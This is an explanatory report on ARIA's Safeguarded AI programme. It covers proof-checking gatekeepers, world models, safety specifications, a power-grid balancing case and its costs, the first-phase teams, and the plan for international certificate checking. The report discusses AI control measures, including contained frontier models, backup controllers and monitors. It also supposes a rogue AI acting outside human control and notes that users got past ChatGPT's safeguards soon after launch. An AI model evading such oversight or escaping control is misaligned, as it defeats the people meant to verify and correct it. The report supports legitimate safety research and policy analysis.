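# From one safeguarded domain to the whole economy: how far ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme expected gatekeepers to reach

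## What is a gatekeeper, and what did ARIA set out to build?

Safeguarded AI is a British research programme that aims to use mathematical proof to make powerful AI safe to use. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched it in 2024. Its central idea is the gatekeeper, a system that allows an AI, or something an AI has produced, to be used only if a checked proof shows that it meets an agreed safety specification. ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper for a single narrow use, such as balancing an electricity grid. It hoped this example would lead to wide agreement that powerful AI should be put into use only in this way.

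Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022*, whose official notes describe a funder with "a tolerance to failure". The agency opened in January 2023 with a remit close to that of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA committed £59 million over four years. The work began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

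David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed the programme and was its first director. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded a research organisation on AI risk, worked with him as technical specialist and took over as director in 2026, while he stayed on as an adviser. Each wrote a public "thesis" for the programme. The gatekeeper comes from the founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), here called the 2024 thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), called the 2026 thesis, replaced it.

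### From a model of the world to a proof

ARIA has used the word "gatekeeper" loosely. Its launch statement describes the gatekeeper as an AI that watches over other AIs, while the 2024 thesis also uses the word for a whole process involving several AIs. In that process, a small conventional program, rather than an AI, determines what goes into use. The other steps exist to produce something that program can check.

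For an AI that is to control part of a power grid, the work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI will act. It would cover how demand changes through the day, how fast generators respond, and what happens when a line fails. Dalrymple planned to further train several copies of a leading general-purpose AI model, each for a particular job. One copy would question scientists, another would read their papers, and others would work from measurements. Each would propose changes to the world model, much as programmers do with shared code, and people would review every change before it went in.

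Another copy would talk with groups of people about the risks and benefits they were willing to accept. These conversations would produce the safety specification, a formal statement of what must not happen, usually with a limit on its probability. Dalrymple wanted to limit these drafting assistants to roughly human level, but he allowed the AI that would search for proofs and the AI that would run the grid to be far beyond it. The difference makes sense because people have to read and judge a world model, whereas a program can check a proof no matter how capable the AI that found it is.

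The controller would then be trained by a method resembling reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, but with the added aim of producing a neural network whose properties can feasibly be proved. If the proof tools find a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation would go back into the training.

Another AI then searches for a proof certificate, which a simple program can check to confirm that the controller meets the specification. One kind on Dalrymple's list is the barrier certificate. In its simplest version, this is a function that is negative at every state where the system may start, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system cannot get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. Finding one may take enormous computation, but checking those three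 properties is much easier.

The checker accepts or rejects the certificate, and only a system with an accepted certificate goes into use. The fuller account in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for people to verify thoroughly. People then don't need to understand the controller or trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker would reject a bad proof. They do have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

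Later in 2024, Dalrymple loosened the requirement to allow estimates that are certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit, provided that the method also searches for the worst cases. This is level 7 on the scale for verification methods used by Dalrymple and colleagues, who hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. An estimate that would only eventually be correct gives no firm upper bound on the risk at deployment. The gatekeeper's appeal comes from the strict version, which requires a checked proof.

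### One chance in ten thousand

The 2024 thesis contains one sample specification. With its notation slightly simplified, it reads:

P(there is a person *v* such that *v* comes to harm under AIController and *v* does not come to harm under DoNothing) < 10⁻⁴

The calculation runs the world model twice with the same unknowns, including the weather, equipment faults and other people's choices. The AI acts in the first run and does nothing in the second. Across all possible sets of unknowns, there must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

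So the limit applies only to harm that the AI adds. A person whom a storm would have injured with or without the AI does not count toward it. Rescues do not offset added harm. If an AI saves a hundred people and injures one who would otherwise have been fine, that injury still counts toward the limit.

How much the formula allows depends on what "do nothing" means. If the AI advises human grid operators, doing nothing leaves those operators in charge, so the standard is demanding. If the AI has sole control, doing nothing could mean a blackout in which many people suffer. The formula then allows much more, because some of the people the AI hurts would have come to harm anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty in an appendix on defining harm. Under their definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of wellbeing when an alternative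 would have led to a better one. The default depends on context, and whoever writes the model has to supply it. They regard the definition as a starting point and describe applying it in a complex model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The sample also doesn't specify a time period. If an operator renewed the certificate daily, each time allowing a new one-in-ten-thousand chance of violation, the chance of at least one violation over a year could reach about 3.6 per cent. Dalrymple offered the formula to illustrate form, so its number shouldn't be read as a safety standard that ARIA adopted.

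### Why a proof about the AI alone will not do

A specification about physical harm has to refer to outcomes in the world, and proving that an AI meets it requires a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs lead to those outcomes. Whether a command to open a circuit breaker hurts anyone, for example, depends on what the breaker is connected to, which can't be learned by studying the AI alone. A model of the world is unnecessary for properties that concern only the AI's inputs and outputs. One can try to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when a few pixels change, for instance, by analysing only the classifier. ARIA chose to work on cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical processes act on each other, as in the circuit breaker example.

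Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a model detailed enough to express the specification and cover the effects that bear on it. Human behaviour is difficult to include because people could hardly audit an accurate model of it. They suggest describing a set of things that people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. This keeps the model readable but makes safety harder to prove.

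A guarantee of this kind holds relative to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong can easily exceed the failure probability the specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a perfect proof over n steps will in reality meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million and a run of 10,000 steps, that bound is about 99 per cent. The remaining one per cent is a hundred times the failure probability allowed in Dalrymple's sample.

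They have several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. A model can include uncertainty, which the proof then takes into account. Any other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them visible so that others can dispute them. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models are possible too. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a gatekeeper needs a model that engineers can read, and accurate predictions inside a neural network are of little use to it. The argument about visible assumptions is better, though it only gives a reason to write assumptions down and provides no evidence that they are true.

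### What testing leaves open

Dalrymple contrasted the gatekeeper with the two methods AI companies mainly relied on. In an evaluation, testers give a model a finite list of prompts, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. If the rate is below some threshold, the company releases the model. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the company releases the model if they fail.

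Dalrymple objects that testing can show that a model has a fault but gives little evidence about prompts that were not tested. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any list of tests could cover. Red teams are ingenious, but they work slowly and cannot try everything. Dalrymple wanted instead a statement that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most a stated figure. He had already made the general case in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), where he pointed to Go programs that were far stronger than any human player but still had surprising weaknesses.

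Dalrymple and colleagues add the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its launch, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. Its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, but those conditions may change if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

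In the car example, a proof would be exposed to the same change. If its world model described drivers in the first year, its certificate would be out of date by the third. But the proof would include a written assumption about how drivers behave, which a monitor could compare with the traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring during use and a trustworthy backup system that can take over when the model no longer fits. They also want testing to continue as one of several layers of protection.

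### Three strands, three objections

Dalrymple divided the programme into three strands: tooling, machine learning and applications. Each was meant to answer a particular doubt. ARIA later renumbered the strands, so this report refers to them by subject.

The tooling strand, called "scaffolding" in the 2024 thesis, addressed the doubt that anyone can state formally what safety in the real world means. ARIA would fund a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates, software to store and check them, and an interface that engineers and epidemiologists could use without being mathematicians. The language had to accommodate differential equations, probabilistic models and neural networks. In the later 2024 revision, Dalrymple also moved to this strand the work on how affected groups should decide which risks are acceptable.

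The machine-learning strand was meant to answer the objection that an AI with a proof attached will never be good enough to compete. It was to demonstrate, in simulation, a trained controller for some important complex system, with proven limits on its risk and better performance and resilience than uncertified systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records that £18 million was to go to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple wanted that organisation to work under tight security, because a method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also help people with bad specifications. ARIA cancelled this strand in November 2025.

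The applications strand addressed the doubt that businesses would ignore provably safe systems and buy ordinary AI, which only real use could settle. Two to four teams were each to apply the tools in one field, and the goal was for an organisation to keep a safeguarded system running in its real operations. Dalrymple argued that safety achieves nothing "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He thought success in any one strand would be worthwhile, but only success in all three would show a path to safe AI on a large scale.

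### What "governed by a gatekeeper" can mean

How far gatekeepers might reach, or their coverage, depends on what counts as passing through one. The programme's documents contain three different arrangements.

The tightest control comes from checking each action while the system runs. Dalrymple describes a design in which a powerful main controller proposes an action, and a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller will very likely still be able to bring the system to safety after that action. If the verifier cannot do so in time, the backup takes over, relying on the previous check for assurance that it can still reach safety. Together, the checks amount to a proof for the whole run, however opaque the main controller is. The difficulty is speed, since the verifier has to keep up with the machinery.

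A gatekeeper can instead certify a controller once, before deployment. This is harder because the proof has to cover every situation within the model, but the controller can then act without having each action checked. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a certificate might run for a limited period, after which the system must pass again or shut down safely. A shorter period leaves less to prove. For a power grid, certifying the controller and checking each action could cover exactly the same decisions, and both restrict what an AI does in the world.

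Certifying software before release works differently. An AI writes or helps to write a program, and a proof shows that the program has certain properties. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating code from C into Rust, where the new program must do what the old one did and be free of specified kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Since changing course in 2025 and 2026, ARIA has put its applications money into this kind of work. It asks teams for security-critical components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, and it is spending £22 million on eight such projects, including work on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

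A proof of that sort constrains only the verified program. It doesn't limit what else the AI that wrote the program can do, or what any AI that later runs on a device containing it can do. A single verified component could be installed on millions of phones, which would be vast coverage if measured by devices, even if no AI system's decisions were subject to a safety specification.

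## What was a single-domain deployment meant to prove?

ARIA meant its first application to show that someone would choose provably safe AI over ordinary AI. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple's test for this was an organisation "maintaining an actual production deployment in practice", which meant an operator would have to rely on a gatekept system for its daily work.

He also required the system itself to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. Robustness alone would be easy to achieve. For example, a grid controller that kept every gas plant running all day would seldom leave the grid short of power, but it would be too expensive to use.

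The call for proposals that Dalrymple issued in August 2024 was more cautious than the thesis. It made practical use by an operator a "stretch goal" for 2028. In the thesis, the applications strand was meant to refute the claim that nobody would use provably safe AI. The call changed this to the claim that such AI would add no economic value beyond ordinary AI. A good simulation could provide much of the evidence against this new claim, but refuting the original one requires a customer.

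HACMS, a DARPA project that used formal verification to build a quadcopter drone resistant to hacking, was a precedent for relying on one example. Dalrymple compared his programme with it in comments for TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). He added that such proofs rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about how an attacker can physically interfere with the machine. HACMS is a fair model for ARIA's technical aim, since one working machine is enough to show that it can be built. It is less useful as a model for the commercial aim, because a demonstration drone can succeed without customers.

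### Seven criteria for a first domain

The thesis lists seven properties that a suitable first application would probably have, and in the call for proposals ARIA expected a candidate to have all seven.

| Criterion | What it asks for | What it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable | The same problem exists at many sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current methods | One-off decisions, such as whether to approve a particular merger |
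| Known in principle | Experts broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it | Treating a disease whose cause is in dispute |
| Predictable in principle | Small differences at the start do not swamp the outcome | Forecasting the weather on a given day next year |
| Needs high trust | Unreliability is what keeps AI out today | Entertainment, media, advertising and sales |
| Free of bias, or with a plan for it | Sound data, or a way to stop a model from amplifying its faults | Predicting crime, unless the team can deal with biased data |
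| Large in scale | Benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Scheduling staff in a single hospital |
| Has a baseline | Some current method, however costly or rough, to compare with | Activities that nobody yet carries out |

Dalrymple mentions advertising and the other low-stakes uses, and he gives crime as an example of where a model can encode bias. The remaining exclusions are inferences from his wording.

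The second and third criteria exclude much of what people hope powerful AI will do. Dalrymple wanted problems that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", and he ruled out those that depend on an unsolved scientific question. For an AI that discovers new physics, there would be no agreed world model in which to judge its safety. His list of candidates doesn't follow these criteria strictly. It includes weather prediction and research planning. Weather forecasts are sensitive to initial conditions beyond a week or two. A research planner can model how long experiments take and which ones depend on others, but it can't know in advance what they will find.

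Proofs have the most commercial value in fields that refuse to use unreliable AI, but those fields usually have regulators, long approval processes and operators who distrust new software. Choosing a domain that demands high trust therefore makes production use by 2028 less likely.

The call's standard for value is billions of pounds in total, while the earlier thesis's was hundreds of millions a year. The two are closer than they look, because a saving of £200 million a year comes to £4 billion over twenty years, before discounting for the delay.

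Dalrymple considered verified software "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, but he excluded it from the call because AI researchers already believed it was possible and valuable. ARIA's job was to change what people thought possible, so he asked for physical systems instead. ARIA has since made verified software the strand's main focus.

Together, the criteria describe a first domain that is well understood, easy to measure and already under some form of control, with owners who have a strong reason to want guarantees. Failure there would be a bad sign for the whole approach, since conditions elsewhere are mostly less favourable. Success would be weaker evidence about fields that don't meet the criteria.

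### What a grid gatekeeper would control

Balancing an electricity grid meets the criteria about as well as anything on Dalrymple's list. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's system, and its *Balancing costs* describes the job. Generation has to match demand every second, or the frequency drifts from the required 50 hertz. The operator also has to keep the flow on each line within safe limits, hold voltages steady, keep capacity in reserve and be able to restart the system after a collapse.

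A controller for this job would decide which generators run and at what output, when batteries charge, and how much spare capacity to hold. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates several such tasks for reinforcement learning. In its transmission task, one AI schedules 54 generators on a standard 118-node test network over 24 hours of British demand, in half-hour steps. At each step it receives 410 numbers describing the system and sets 108 values, some on/off and others continuous. Its reward is higher when it spends less.

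Pan and colleagues' simulator contains part of what a world model would need. It limits how quickly each generator can change its output, makes a plant stay on or off for a minimum time, and calculates the flow on each line. But it could not support every specification ARIA had in mind. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives examples such as "never let voltage drop below X level" and "always maintain Y minutes of backup power". The transmission task uses a common simplification, called DC power flow, that treats voltage as constant, so it cannot represent a rule about low voltage. The half-hour steps are also too long to track frequency, which can collapse in seconds. Pan and colleagues do use the fuller AC equations for local networks. A world model for national balancing would need those equations and much shorter time steps, both of which make proofs harder.

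The word "never" causes trouble too. Enough simultaneous equipment failures will black out any grid, so a usable specification has to list the failures that the grid must survive or put a limit on probability. With the threshold for frequency incidents from NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), an illustration of the second kind might read:

P(within 24 hours, the frequency is more than 0.3 Hz away from 50 Hz for over 60 seconds, or a line exceeds its limit, or backup power falls below Y minutes) < p

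Someone has to choose p. Dalrymple points to nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 per year, or about one in 3.65 million per day if spread evenly over the year.

Pan and colleagues handle safety differently. They record separate "safety costs" for overloaded lines and for shortfalls in reserve. Their framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which in its standard form asks an AI to maximise its expected reward while keeping each expected cost below a limit. This is closer to ARIA's kind of specification than it may seem. If N is the number of violations in a day, then

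P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

A proof that the average number of violations is below p would therefore also show that the chance of any violation is below p. But the benchmark measures its costs by running the simulator, which is not a proof. To be 95 per cent confident of a daily failure rate below one in 3.65 million, a tester would need about 11 million simulated days, or some 30,000 years, without a violation. Pan and colleagues designed their simulator to run entirely on graphics chips, which might make such a run feasible. The result would still hold only for conditions drawn in the same proportions as in the simulator.

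The backup controller matters most when an order is hard to reverse. Suppose on a windy evening the main controller proposes to shut down a gas plant to save money, and the plant can't restart for several hours. Before the order goes out, the verifier checks whether the backup could still keep the grid within its limits if the wind dropped or a large line failed. If the verifier can't establish this in time, the backup takes over and the gas plant stays on.

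Dalrymple's backup gives up some performance for guarantees that hold in a wider range of situations. Today's grid practice would be a natural candidate for the backup, since operators already keep plants running at part load as "spinning reserve". Much of the system's value depends on how often the backup has to take over. If the verifier were slow, the grid would spend much of the day on the backup's cautious settings and the savings would shrink.

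The gatekeeper would check only the operator's own orders, not the bids that generating companies submit to the electricity market. Pan and colleagues treat bidding as a separate task with five competing AIs, each seeking its own profit. The operator's world model would have to allow for a range of bids that the operator does not control. The gatekeeper also would not cover market rules, decisions about where to build new lines, or government policy on how much wind or nuclear power the country should have. Dalrymple listed long-term network planning as a possible application, but it would need a separate world model covering decades of demand, and a certificate for tonight's dispatch would not apply to it.

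### Seven billion pounds or three

Part of the grid's appeal was how much it cost to balance. At the launch, ARIA said that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even small improvements could save huge sums. In June 2025, Dalrymple put the cost at over £3 billion a year. NESO now reports £3,093 million for the year to March 2026, excluding winter contingency costs. The previous year's total was £2.7 billion, up 10 per cent from the year before that, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*.

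So Dalrymple's figure was a little high when he published it and is about right today. ARIA's £7 billion is more than twice any of the later totals, so it is a poor guide to what a controller could save now. The launch statement gives no breakdown of the figure, but exceptionally high gas prices in 2022/23 may account for some of the difference.

Thermal constraints accounted for £1.7 billion of the £2.7 billion spent in 2024/25, so most of the money didn't go on matching supply and demand from second to second. These constraints arise when lines can't safely carry all the power that the market would send through them. When wind farms in Scotland produce more than the lines to the south can take, NESO pays for them to generate less and for other plants to generate more. A controller can't enlarge those lines, nor can it lower the price of gas, which also affects the cost. March 2026 was the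 most expensive month of the latest year, at £373 million. Wind farms had to hold back about 1.5 terawatt-hours that month, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up the price of power.

Better operation can still reduce these costs. NESO can reroute power over the existing network, and it reports saving £536 million in constraint costs through its work with the network owners in the first three months of 2026. Because NESO's methods are improving, a new AI would have to beat the ones in use when it is deployed.

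Whether the grid meets ARIA's threshold of hundreds of millions of pounds a year depends on which costs the controller can affect. Cutting the whole bill by a tenth would save about £310 million, which would be enough. If the controller could affect only the costs unrelated to constraints, roughly £1 billion in 2024/25, it would have to cut them by a fifth to save £200 million. These percentages are the improvements that the programme's case for the grid required, not forecasts.

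Larger savings may come from decisions that would never pass through the gatekeeper. According to pv magazine, NESO's analysis is that building transmission lines faster could save billions of pounds a year. LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026) estimates that pricing reforms could reduce constraint costs in 2030 by up to 60 per cent. NESO also warns that some actions to lower balancing costs require more investment elsewhere in the system, so consumers don't always receive the full saving.

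The balancing bill does not include the benefit of avoiding blackouts, which Dalrymple discussed at the start of his 2025 article. The blackout in Spain and Portugal that April caused at least eight deaths and damage that he estimated in the billions of euros. Britain's grid is already reliable enough that an AI would struggle to improve on it. In March 2026, NESO recorded no frequency incident above its reporting threshold and no case of voltage outside its limits. With failures this rare, years of live operation might not show whether an AI was more robust than the people it replaced. Most of the evidence for greater robustness would have to come from the world model and the proof, but the live deployment was supposed to persuade customers to trust them in the first place.

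### What the first-phase teams built

ARIA started looking for applications before it had any tools. Dalrymple brought this work forward after feedback on the first version of his thesis, so that the people building the tools would learn early what users needed. The funding call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, some developing products and others representing organisations that might use them. Their projects were to last 12 to 15 months and end by March 2026.

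The teams would write world models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones. They also had to give ARIA a graded series of test problems, data or simulators, ways to measure performance, and a credible route to deployment. A second phase, with about £8.2 million for fewer teams, would produce a proof of concept and then a product ready for use. ARIA cancelled that phase in 2026 but let the existing projects finish. The first phase's average of about half a million pounds per team paid for research into what users need. That phase could hardly have passed the production test by itself, and Dalrymple had not designed it to.

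The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work. One of the two Oxford projects, SAGEflex, deals with the edges of the grid, where millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could shift their demand to match supply. Oxford compares the potential of small changes in their use to the output of several large power plants. Controlling so many devices centrally would be too complex, so Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster are studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AIs learn to act locally towards a shared goal. They think grid companies have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

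SAGEflex fits the trust criterion well and the baseline criterion less well. If central dispatch can't cope with millions of devices, there is no existing full-scale controller to compare with, though a team can still compare on smaller networks. The devices are also harder to model than a generator, because their behaviour depends on when people drive and how warm they like their homes.

The project set out to produce a series of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by Morstyn's research group, PSAL Oxford. The group names two main outputs so far, both learning methods. One comes from *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which trains a separate neural network for each device. In use, each network acts on its own local observations and doesn't communicate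 with the others. The networks must therefore learn to coordinate during training, which uses a model of how power flows through the local grid.

Zhou and colleagues use a primal–dual method for this, which penalises constraint violations and raises the penalty for as long as they continue. This pushes the networks towards staying within the grid's limits, but doesn't by itself certify that they always will. A certificate would have to cover all the devices together, because a thousand cars can each charge at a reasonable rate and still overload the transformer they share.

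In the second output, Morstyn and a colleague used reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits on an AI data centre's processors in real time, so that the centre could help steady the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford describes this as a demonstration of potential, and neither listed output is a working gatekeeper.

SAINTES, another first-phase project, works on decision support for energy systems. Two of its leaders also co-wrote *PowerZooJax*, although it is unclear whether ARIA funded that benchmark. The benchmark is close to what the call asked for at this stage, with fixed tasks, recorded violations and a common way to compare controllers. It also tests controllers under stressful conditions unlike those they trained on.

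SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines led by the start-up HASH, spent much of its effort on potential customers. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This work is the most direct evidence the strand gathered about what buyers want, but neither the interviews nor the models show a gatekept system in use.

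Dalrymple also reports two other projects involving medicines. Researchers at AstraZeneca are developing a mathematical framework to simulate the manufacture of biological drugs, and the company Lindus Health is working on the design of clinical trials. Trials don't fit neatly with the requirement that the science be known in principle, since they are run because no one knows how well a treatment works. But the statistics of trial design are well understood, so a specification could limit the chance of approving a useless drug, or the number of patients who continue to receive an inferior treatment, without predicting which treatment is better.

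In the second Oxford project, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker are applying the idea to office work by building a method for checking AI that runs or analyses business processes. They describe a process as a probabilistic model and use PRISM, an established verification tool, to calculate how likely the model is to reach an unwanted state. For an AI that handles invoices, such a state might be paying the same bill twice. Such a mistake rarely injures anyone, so the case for a proof depends more on money and reliability than on physical safety. Other first-phase teams worked on telecommunications and driving.

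ARIA has reported no production use by any of the nine teams. SAILS, with its industrial partners, appears to be the closest to it, and ARIA has said that it may extend a few projects that made exceptional progress. ARIA had also promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to the graded test problems, and application teams were to judge whether the machine-learning strand had succeeded. ARIA cancelled that strand four months before the teams were due to finish.

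## How was one working domain supposed to lead to general use?

Dalrymple expected one successful demonstration to start a chain of events that would leave the world much safer from AI. The 2024 thesis doesn't number the links, but it contains five:

1. In one domain, such as grid balancing, a gatekept AI does better than existing operations.
2. Scientists come to agree that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is workable.
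3. Organisations adopt gatekept AI wherever reliability matters.
4. The leading AI powers agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees.
5. Those systems help to build defences that can withstand a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control.

Dalrymple called this part of his argument an "aspirational theory of change" (a theory of change is a funder's account of how its work will lead to the result it wants). He claimed only that the consensus would "enable" the powers to agree, not that they would. The steps also don't follow strictly in order, because he says countries would earn the profits from gatekept AI "along the way", while the agreement held. Adoption would make the agreement affordable, but he gives little reason to think it would bring the agreement about.

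### From a demonstration to a consensus

Few researchers were working on quantitative guarantees in 2024. Dalrymple attributed this to a common view that such guarantees were impossible, or would take too long and deliver too little compared with using frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) directly. A working system would show that they were possible. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said in ARIA's launch statement that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

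Dalrymple wanted scientists to agree on much more than whether the approach was possible. They would have to accept that it is feasible to use frontier AI only inside systems with guarantees, and that such systems could eventually protect humanity from rogue AI. They would also need to believe that this would take less than 15 years, and that in the meantime gatekept AI would yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI (AI used without a required proof of safety).

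A grid pilot would be good evidence of feasibility in one carefully chosen domain, and it would add one figure to an estimate of economic value. It would provide hardly any evidence about how well defences against rogue AI would work or how many years they would take to build. Yet in Dalrymple's chart of the payoffs, a successful programme cuts the expected wait from 30 years to 13, and a proof about generators and power lines is weak support for so large a revision.

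### A universal method for narrow products

Dalrymple's stated goal was to show that the gatekeeper workflow could be "a viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable applications of AI. "Universal" here describes the method of producing the tools. ARIA later described the aim as a "general-purpose AI workflow" for building tools that each serve one domain. Under ARIA's 2025 call for the machine-learning strand, the frontier AI would stay contained in a secure facility, and only narrower products with guarantees would leave it.

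Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between individual applications, which may be narrow, and a workflow that produces many of them, which could still have wide reach. Dalrymple had never relied on verifying a general AI as a whole. In his 2023 paper for ARIA, he concedes that this may be impossible and proposes using such an AI to write specifications and then find solutions that people can certify.

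Some activities fall outside even this wide reach. As with the first domain, Dalrymple left out "entertainment, media, advertising, and sales", where reliability matters less. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks it fits poorly where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

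These gaps do little harm to voluntary adoption, since media companies can keep using ordinary AI. They matter a great deal if the leading powers promise to use only gatekept AI, because someone must then decide whether to ban a powerful chatbot or exempt it. Dalrymple's wording leaves the answer unclear. One passage applies the restriction to "frontier AI systems", which would have included the leading chatbots of 2024. Another applies it only to superhuman AI, which would have allowed those chatbots but stopped their stronger successors.

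A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, made a related complaint. He wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend the method's feasibility, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue for its importance. He granted that these are often different advocates. Dalrymple, however, makes both arguments in the 2024 thesis, and the step from one to the other depends on the workflow spreading.

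### What carries over to the next domain

Dalrymple argues that the approach would spread because unreliability keeps AI out of many valuable fields, and guarantees would open them. In its call for applications, ARIA likewise expected a proof of concept to prompt further research to repeat the result in other areas. Both expectations depend on ordinary AI staying unreliable. If it became dependable enough for railways and hospitals without proofs, buyers would have less reason to wait for a version with a gatekeeper.

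The second domain also has to take less work than the first. Dalrymple hoped to achieve this with the tooling strand's common modelling language, which he called a "meta-ontology". An ontology for power grids would list generators, lines and batteries and how they connect, and would be useless to an epidemiologist. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing such descriptions in any field, as differential equations can describe both a swinging pendulum and a spreading disease. Dalrymple took the idea partly from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that researchers should build in methods for discovering the world's complexity rather than their own picture of it.

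No existing framework suits every job. Differential equations work well for voltages that change smoothly. Markov processes, in which a system moves at random from one state to another, are better for equipment that breaks down. Petri nets track items through stages, such as orders through a warehouse. Dalrymple wanted one language that could express all of these and more, including large language models treated as probabilistic programs. An epidemic model could then supply a grid model with the change in electricity demand during a lockdown, although combining the two models' safety guarantees is harder than combining the models.

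Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this aim and compares it, in its most ambitious form, to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. Codd gave organisations a common way to store records, but each one still had to collect its own. Likewise, a team moving from grids to medicines could reuse the language, the checker and the software, but people would have to write and audit a new world model and agree on a new specification.

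Ammann argued in 2025 that costs would fall over time because a world model and specification can serve one AI model after another. The saving is greatest when a better controller replaces an old one in the same field, and smaller when a field has no world model yet. The language is also unfinished. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said that the funded work had so far been mostly theory and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

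### Letting rivals check each other

Dalrymple required the tooling strand to publish its code under permissive open-source licences, and allowed patents only with a pledge not to use them aggressively. He wanted ideas to spread quickly, but his larger aim was for the tools to become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which countries and companies could check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed rules. That would have been harder if many different parties had held private rights over the software.

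If the United States and China agreed on a world model and a safety specification for some use of AI, an American laboratory would send Chinese officials the certificate for its system. The officials would run it through their own copy of the checker, whose code they could inspect first, so they wouldn't have to trust the laboratory or its AI.

Ammann argues that test results are much harder for a rival to trust, because the developer would probably have to hand over a lot of sensitive data to make them convincing. She also suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so that the developer could keep the details of its system secret.

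The officials would still have to know that the certificate describes the system actually running. Ammann quotes a critic, Andrew Dickson, who asks how anyone can tell that the machine in the proof is the one in front of them. She answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a system, with help from tamper-resistant hardware, but her 2026 thesis still lists the problem as an open challenge.

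An agreement to use only gatekept AI would need evidence beyond these certificates. Each certificate covers one system, so even with a thousand valid certificates, China could not rule out an uncertified system in another American data centre. Ammann mentions a kind of proof that comes closer, which would show that a computing cluster had stayed within an agreed limit on training computation, but it would work only for clusters the other side knew about.

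Sharing the checker also wouldn't have enabled rivals to build systems that could pass it. The machine-learning strand would keep its methods secret, and Dalrymple left its managers to arrange what to share with partners abroad. During the programme, he looked for collaboration particularly with countries whose citizens don't need British security clearance to research sensitive technology. Those countries don't include China, the most important rival, so bringing it in was left to later diplomacy.

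ARIA kept its plan for open tools when it changed course in 2025, but Dalrymple gave a different reason for the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says AI companies could use the tools to train their models in formal reasoning.

### Defences against a rogue AI

The agreement was supposed to buy time to build defences, after which Dalrymple thought it would be safe to release superhuman AI from its restrictions. He named defence as an eventual application of gatekept systems but didn't explain how it would work. The programme's safety specifications were to concentrate on harm "from within the system itself". Proving that a controller won't cause a blackout doesn't prove that the grid will survive an attack, so even a successful grid pilot might have contributed little to those defences.

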